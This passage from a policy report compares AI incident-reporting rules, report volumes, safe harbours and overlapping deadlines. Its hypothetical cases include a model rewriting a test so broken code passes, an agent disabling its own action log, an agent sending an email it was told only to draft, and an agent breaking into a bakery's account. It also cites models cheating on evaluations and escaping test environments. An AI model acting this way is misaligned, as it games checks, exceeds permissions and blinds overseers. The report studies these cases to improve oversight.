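- plans to fix failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons.

Better tracing would have helped the moderator of the German wiki more than any change to the trigger.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would base reporting on the developer's own safety case. Before releasing a model, the developer would write this safety case as a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The developer would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the argument. For example, if the argument relied on the model being unable to find new software flaws, the first one it found would be reportable even if nobody exploited it.

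This avoids a general definition of misalignment and makes the developer say in advance what would weaken its claims. But a developer could write claims so vague that few events would weaken them, so someone would have to review the argument first. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such arguments for internal use.

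### Three invented events

Suppose three things happen at one developer in the same week, and none of them does any harm.

- A model under test has to repair a broken program. It rewrites the test so that the broken program passes.
- An agent maintaining the developer's servers overnight switches off the log of its own actions for 40 minutes. It finishes the job and switches the log back on.
- An agent has to draft a conference invitation and save it for review. It emails the invitation to the speaker, who is pleased and accepts.

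The missing log should worry the developer most, because without it the developer cannot check what the agent did for 40 minutes. The triggers apply very differently to the three events.

| Trigger | Rewritten test | Missing log | Unauthorised email |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misaligned behaviour" (Australia) | Yes | Yes, unless the company calls it an error | Yes, unless the company calls it an error |
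| Deception or loss of control (FRONTIER Act, July version) | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely |
| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | If "significant" | Yes | If "significant" |
| Near miss, in the usual sense of nearly causing serious harm | No | Unclear | No |
| Changes what people believe about risk (Arnold and Llerena) | Early cases only | Yes | Unlikely |
| Weakens a safety case (Ortega, if extended to internal use) | If the case relies on that test | If the case relies on logs | Unlikely |

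Under the state laws already in force, the missing log would be reportable only if it amounted to deception that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A near-miss rule based on physical harm could easily miss it too. To show that the agent nearly caused serious harm, an investigator would need to know what it did during those 40 minutes, when the log was switched off. The better an agent hid its actions, the weaker the case for a report would be. The agencies' definition avoids this problem because switching off a log compromises human oversight whatever the agent does next.

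A small change in wording can reverse the result. In a press release about the joint guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The emailed invitation led someone to change their plans, so it arguably had a real-world impact. The missing log affected only the developer's own records, so it probably had none. A company that relied on the press release might report the invitation but not the log.

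The phrase "misaligned behaviour" would leave room to argue about whether switching off the log counted. The agent might have done it to free disk space for its task, and the company could sincerely call that a housekeeping mistake. A rule that listed conduct such as disabling, altering or evading monitoring would avoid that dispute.

### How many reports a broad trigger would produce

AI models cheat so often that reports of it could overwhelm a regulator. Arnold and Llerena note that METR has found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model that was supposed to update a web application submitted a screenshot of a fake version instead.

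Suppose a developer's agents complete 200,000 tasks a day, or 73 million a year, and the rates of misbehaviour are as follows.

| Behaviour | Invented rate | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a test or task | 1 in 100 | 730,000 |
| Sending an unauthorised but harmless message | 1 in 10,000 | 7,300 |
| Switching off a log | 1 in 10 million | About 7 |

If each case of misaligned behaviour had to be reported, this one developer would file more than four times as many notices as DLA Piper estimated for data breaches across Europe. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 35 full-time officials a year, and only about seven of the notices would concern a missing log.

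Breakouts from test environments are much rarer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands may have occurred over the summer of 2026. A thousand over three months would be about 11 a day across the industry, which a small office could handle. The FRONTIER Act's trigger would therefore be manageable even on its broadest reading, whereas Australia's phrase would need a threshold or a separate arrangement for common misbehaviour.

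Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Ortega developed the safety-case trigger, warns that overly complicated definitions also cause delay. Companies take longer to decide whether an event counts, and any attack continues in the meantime.

### The incentive to look less hard

All these triggers depend on someone noticing the event. Anthropic could report its break-ins because it had searched its old test records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and a new duty with penalties attached would give it another reason not to search.

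Honestly reported counts can also mislead. Suppose that at each of two developers, agents switch off their logs 40 times in a year. The first developer monitors 90% of its agents' work and finds 36 cases, while the second monitors 10% and finds four. A regulator that saw only the totals would investigate the first developer, although the second knows far less about its agents. If both also had to report what share of the work they monitored, the regulator could estimate about 40 cases at each. That estimate would be too low if the agents could tell when they were being monitored and behaved better at those times.

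Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments, and the same reasoning supports a minimum duty to monitor. The October guidance recommends that companies watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work, but companies can ignore it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the guidance warns against relying on AI alone. A regulator could require developers to periodically plant known examples of misbehaviour in their records and report how many the monitors caught.

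Safe harbours would reduce the legal risk of looking for misaligned behaviour by limiting how plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a candid report. GovAI recommends a trial, which seems sensible because the details are difficult. Protecting only the report would still let victims sue using other evidence, but a company worried about liability might stay silent. If the protection also covered the conduct, a company could run a reckless test and gain immunity by reporting it promptly. A compromise would be to protect early reports of events that harmed nobody and keep liability for actual damage.

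Periodic summaries would suit common misbehaviour much better than separate notices. Every three months, a developer could report how often its agents had cheated, for example on 1% of tasks, up from 0.6%, and describe any new methods. A regulator would learn more from that than from 180,000 separate forms. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. They also suggest that companies send a short first notice and add details once they have dealt with the incident. But an average can hide a single alarming case, so a missing log would still need its own report.

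Slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), already allow for such a split by separating the continuous exchange of safety information from formal notices about qualifying incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

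A fall in the number of reports would be hard to interpret even with good monitoring. A developer that trains its models against the misbehaviour it detects might teach them to behave well or only to avoid detection, and the quarterly figures would improve either way. This is a good reason to have outsiders check. Johnson reports that critics want established cybersecurity firms to do more of this work, rather than a few small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Employees could also report problems. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's own staff, file a report. However, it dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so the bill would not protect an engineer from being fired for reporting a missing log.

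## Which rules catch misalignment, and how the two kinds can be combined

The table below shows how the reporting duties apply to the four incidents of 2026 and to two imagined cases. In the chatbot case, a chatbot built on one of the most capable models persuades a user to stop taking heart medicine, and the user spends a week in hospital. The biased device is the eye-disease software that missed more cases in Black patients and left two people blind in one eye. People use both products in the EU and the US. "Arguable" means informed lawyers could disagree, and "not" means there was no duty or only a strained argument for one. The table includes duties under the postponed parts of the EU AI Act, and under the New York and Illinois laws, as if they already applied.

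| Duty | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal | Visa forms | Chatbot injury | Biased device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data breach | Arguable | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| Cyber incident (NIS2, CIRCIA) | Arguable | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| Securities (Item 1.05) | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| Consumer product safety | Not | Not | Not | Not | Arguable | Not |
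| Medical devices | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not | Reportable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not | Arguable |
| AI Act, most capable models | Arguable | Not | Not | Not | Reportable | Not |
| Critical safety incident (three US states) | Arguable | Not | Not | Not | Not | Not |

Product liability is left out because it never requires a report, although the people injured in the last two cases might be able to claim compensation.

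Only two of the 48 entries are clear duties to report, one under an older rule and one under an AI-specific rule. Both arise because someone was injured, and both would still apply if an ordinary software bug had caused the injury. The German wiki, the Medicare portal and the visa forms are marked "not" in every row because the agents did none of the kinds of damage that these laws list. Whether a rule catches misalignment therefore depends more on whether its trigger requires harm than on whether it mentions AI. A behaviour-based trigger, such as the control incident that US agencies defined in October, would fit all three cases much better.

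AI-specific rules change who must report. In the Hugging Face case, any duty under data-protection or cyber law fell on the victim, while any duty under the AI Act or the state laws fell on OpenAI.

The choice of cases puts the older rules at a disadvantage. Six everyday failures, such as an assistant sending one patient's test results to another, would produce many more clear duties, nearly all under older law.

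### The case for existing categories

Easterbrook (1996), an American judge, made the classic argument against writing separate law for a new technology in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He observed that courts hear many cases about horses, because people buy them, race them and get kicked by them. A law course that collected these cases would be shallow, since the sales belong to contract law and the kicks to the law of injuries. Easterbrook thought the same of "cyberlaw" and advised lawyers to develop sound general rules and apply them to computer networks. He also doubted that anyone could predict the technology well enough to tailor law to it, and expected current knowledge of it to be out of date within five years.

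Both points apply to AI incidents. If a hospital's drug pump gives a patient ten times the right dose, its maker has to report the event whether the fault is in a valve or a neural network. Under an AI-specific rule, somebody must first decide whether the pump contains AI, which would not help the patient. The OECD's definition, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes as the foundation for the EU's, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A pump that sets doses by a formula fitted to past patients might or might not meet that definition.

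The record on prediction also supports Easterbrook. The EU adopted its data-breach duty six years before the release of ChatGPT, and it applied unamended to ChatGPT's first known breach. But the EU had to postpone most of the AI Act's high-risk rules before they applied to anyone.

Existing regulators are also more likely to be able to act on a report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that has only been proposed in a bill. Well over half of the other 113 have such powers. The study also found that a financial regulator's guidance can change what firms do even when it isn't legally binding, because they know the regulator may raise it at their next supervisory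 meeting.

New mandates can also collect too much information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies and still "not produce information that's all that useful". A duty to report all misaligned behaviour could cover incidents as minor as one mentioned in the same article, in which an AI agent bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. Thierer instead proposes focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. That would still be an AI-specific rule, so his warning supports a narrow category rather than none.

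Thierer added that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replied that a company could use its record of reporting and fixing problems to show a court that it had acted reasonably. But if a company reported a fault and then ignored it, the report would be evidence against the company.

### The case for AI-specific categories

General rules often depend on unstated facts about the world, as Lessig (1999) argued in *The Law of the Horse*, a reply to Easterbrook. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the seller can see that a customer is a child. The same ban largely fails online because a website operator cannot see this. Lawmakers can then change the rule or push for a change in the technology, such as a digital ID that marks a user as a child.

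Breach rules depend on similar unwritten facts. They place the duty to report on the victim, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, because criminals can't be expected to report their own crimes. But a developer whose agent breaks into a server is an established company that would probably obey a duty to report. Developers also see the danger earlier, which Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry", though they add that developers have the least incentive to report it.

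Lessig's argument doesn't always lead to a new incident category, though. Requiring every agent to identify the company running it would change the technology and make several older remedies usable again.

Another argument for AI-specific rules is that one model can fail in many sectors at once. Suppose a fault in a popular model leads to a wrong diagnosis, a refused loan and a shop's deleted stock list. The health and financial regulators might each receive one report, and the shop would have nobody to report to. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with individually small harms. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might score two or three on the researchers' five-point severity scale, but together they would score four or five. The AI Act and California's SB 53 have no working procedure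 for combining such cases.

The existing EU law on computer failures at banks and insurers partly addresses this problem by requiring firms to group incidents that share a root cause. The middle-power study found no AI-specific rule that does so. But a bank can group only its own incidents. Finding the link between the diagnosis, the loan and the stock list would require a body that receives reports from every sector, and the same study found no instrument that creates one in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

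Easterbrook's preferred remedy, clear property rights that let the people affected bargain with one another, also works badly here because the wiki's moderator could not bargain with an unknown company. Lessig described what tends to happen when people have to protect themselves. In 1998 the operators of a private blacklist against junk email listed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because they disapproved of how it ran its mail servers. Hewlett-Packard, which used the blacklist, rejected MIT's messages, and MIT planned to reject Hewlett-Packard's in return. Lessig thought a law aimed at the senders of junk email would be simpler and more direct. The volunteers who now search obscure wikis for stray AI agents are in a similar position to the blacklist's operators, but they can't block anyone.

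### What a borrowed channel inherits

The middle-power study gives some idea of how governments have handled this choice. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, India, Japan and Brazil. Its 105 records on incident reporting consist of 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting and 78 cases where the researchers looked for a provision and found none. Eight of the twenty have no reporting provision.

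Eight of the 27 provisions send AI reports through a channel that already existed for another purpose, such as financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or online safety. The study's main finding about these channels is that they keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may create no duty to report, "however severe its consequences". The older rules in the table above have the same weakness.

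Most of the other provisions are weak too. Only three of the 27 set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are in EU law, and the third covers the Brazilian courts' own use of generative AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

The study can't show whether borrowing is a bad idea. Seven of the eight borrowed channels appear in guidance rather than binding law, which may explain some of their weakness. The researchers also left out laws that cover AI only incidentally, such as ordinary data-breach notification, so a gap in their data doesn't mean that nobody would have to report. The same caution applies to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which concludes that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fall outside any incident reporting framework.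 That may be true of AI-specific frameworks, but medical device rules often still cover a clinic that uses AI to read scans.

### Four ways to combine them

To compare the options, suppose an agent that a developer is testing guesses the password to a bakery's account with its supplier and cancels the next day's flour order. The bakery loses a morning's sales and assumes an employee cancelled the order by mistake.

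Since 2022, India's cyber agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. Khaitan & Co (2026), an Indian law firm, notes that the agency repeated this requirement in a new blueprint on AI-enabled threats. According to the middle-power study, CERT-In's guidance now includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger the six-hour duty. Adding AI events to an existing duty is quick and cheap because it needs no new agency or form.

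It is less useful for misalignment. CERT-In wrote its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) mainly to help organisations defend themselves, and its guidelines for technology providers describe people who use AI to find weaknesses and attack faster. The bakery could not report a break-in it had mistaken for a colleague's error. The new wording also does not clearly require the developer to report what its agent did to someone else.

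Israel adapted an existing reporting duty more carefully. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, whether in their own dealings or a customer's. The authority can therefore find the AI-related reports later, which is difficult in the US database of medical device failures.

**A sector regulator can have its own AI category.** The best-known example is the US road safety agency's category for automated driving. California's motor vehicle department goes further by collecting the distance that test vehicles drive as well as their collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's records with 75 driverless-car incidents that the AI Incident Database had gathered from media reports. The media-based incidents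 appeared an average of 170 days late, and 57% of the months studied had none. The researchers regarded the official data as a reliable measure of the incident rate, and concluded that statistical models using media reports could not replace it without expert judgement.

This approach works where a regulator already knows the companies and can measure how much they use the technology. It would not help the bakery, because no sector regulator is responsible for agents that break into other people's accounts.

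A legislature could instead create a **residual AI category**, requiring developers to report listed kinds of behaviour only when no other law does. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems already works partly this way, since it leaves the reporting of many injuries to older laws but still covers infringements of fundamental rights. A residual duty triggered by unauthorised access would cover the bakery case even if the bakery never noticed the access.

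A developer could wrongly decide that another law applies and report to nobody. The draft EU guidance on critical infrastructure shows how this can happen, because it would excuse a software supplier whenever its customer has to report. A safer rule would require the AI report by default and excuse a developer only if it had itself reported the same facts to another authority.

**A single report can be shared among authorities.** The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of many kinds of accident. Wei and Heim describe how it passes pollution reports to the environmental agency and train accident reports to the railway agency, so the person reporting doesn't need to know which agency is responsible. The EU's proposed single entry point would do something similar for reports of data breaches and cyber incidents, but not for AI Act reports.

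Sharing reports doesn't create new duties, so on its own it would leave the bakery's case unreported. It works best alongside a residual category, because it reduces the harm when a company sends a report to the wrong place.

### CSET's hybrid model and the evidence from nine industries

The most developed plan for sharing reports is in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET proposes mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. One national authority would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own field, and an independent board would investigate significant incidents. A companion CSET paper lists what each report should contain, including the type of incident, the harm,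 technical data, the people affected and the circumstances.

CSET based the plan on experience in other fields. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Reporting worked better in transport, partly because independent boards investigate root causes and regulators use the findings.

Wei and Heim's review of nine industries supports collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91% reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority.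 A citizen reporting form on a government website would therefore miss many problems unless companies also had to pass on serious complaints.

Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Experience in the nine industries also shows that sharing reports does not remove the conflict between learning from incidents and punishing them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A shared system could give the regulator the full report and other laboratories a version without names, much as NASA does for aviation. There are so few frontier developers, though, that removing names might not hide who was involved.

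CSET's plan does not specify which events companies must report. If a government adopted the plan but required reports only when someone was injured, it would receive no report about the bakery, even if the system was well organised.

### Duplicate reports and conflicting deadlines

If regulators use both kinds of rules, some incidents will need several reports. Suppose a large listed developer sells cloud computing in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 9 am on a Monday, it learns that one of its agents has evaded its controls, shut down part of the cloud service and exposed customers' names and addresses. A hospital briefly lost its patient monitors as a result, and a patient was injured. The danger has passed, and the developer decides the same day that the incident is material to investors.

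| Report due | Duty | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 am | NIS2 early warning | National cyber authority |
| Thursday, 9 am | NIS2 fuller notification | National cyber authority |
| Thursday, 9 am | Personal-data breach | Data protection authority |
| Thursday, 9 am | New York critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, 9 am | Illinois critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
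| Friday | Form 8-K | SEC, and so the public |
| Saturday | Serious incident under the Code | AI Office |
| Tuesday, two weeks later | California critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |

Eight reports are a small expense for a company of this size, but the people investigating what the agent did would have to do much of the work. The reports also require different levels of certainty. The company can tell the cyber authority on Tuesday that it doesn't yet know the cause, but on Friday it must publish a statement that investors could later call misleading. Its lawyers may want every earlier report to be as guarded as that statement.

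Cybersecurity already has this problem. Wei and Heim cite a US government count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. Adding AI rules one at a time could create similar duplication. A common first notice, due within 72 hours and limited to the facts every authority needs, would remove much of the repetition. Authorities that need to restore a service could still ask for a 24-hour warning, and each regulator could ask for further details later.

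Some duplication is useful, however. When Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash report, California's motor vehicle department learned of it from another agency. If every authority receives an identical report from the same company, they cannot find an omission by comparing reports. Reports from victims and the public would let them catch some omissions.

### Regulators who cannot read the report

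A report about an AI agent can also be hard for the recipient to understand. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording each step an agent took, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and its messages to other agents. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, but does not specify that they must include tool use or changes to memory. A case officer who mostly handles misaddressed letters would struggle to understand thousands of lines of such records. Even METR's specialists needed AI to read most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

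Governments often keep the necessary skills and powers in separate institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but can't order a developer to change one. Eleven jurisdictions in the middle-power study have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Elsewhere, a shared report could go to both institutions, so that the evaluators could work out what the agent had done and a regulator could require the company to fix the problem.

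Wider sharing creates a security risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports could leak confidential data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Agents' logs can contain passwords and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. The full logs should therefore go only to the evaluators and the regulator handling the case, while other authorities receive a summary.
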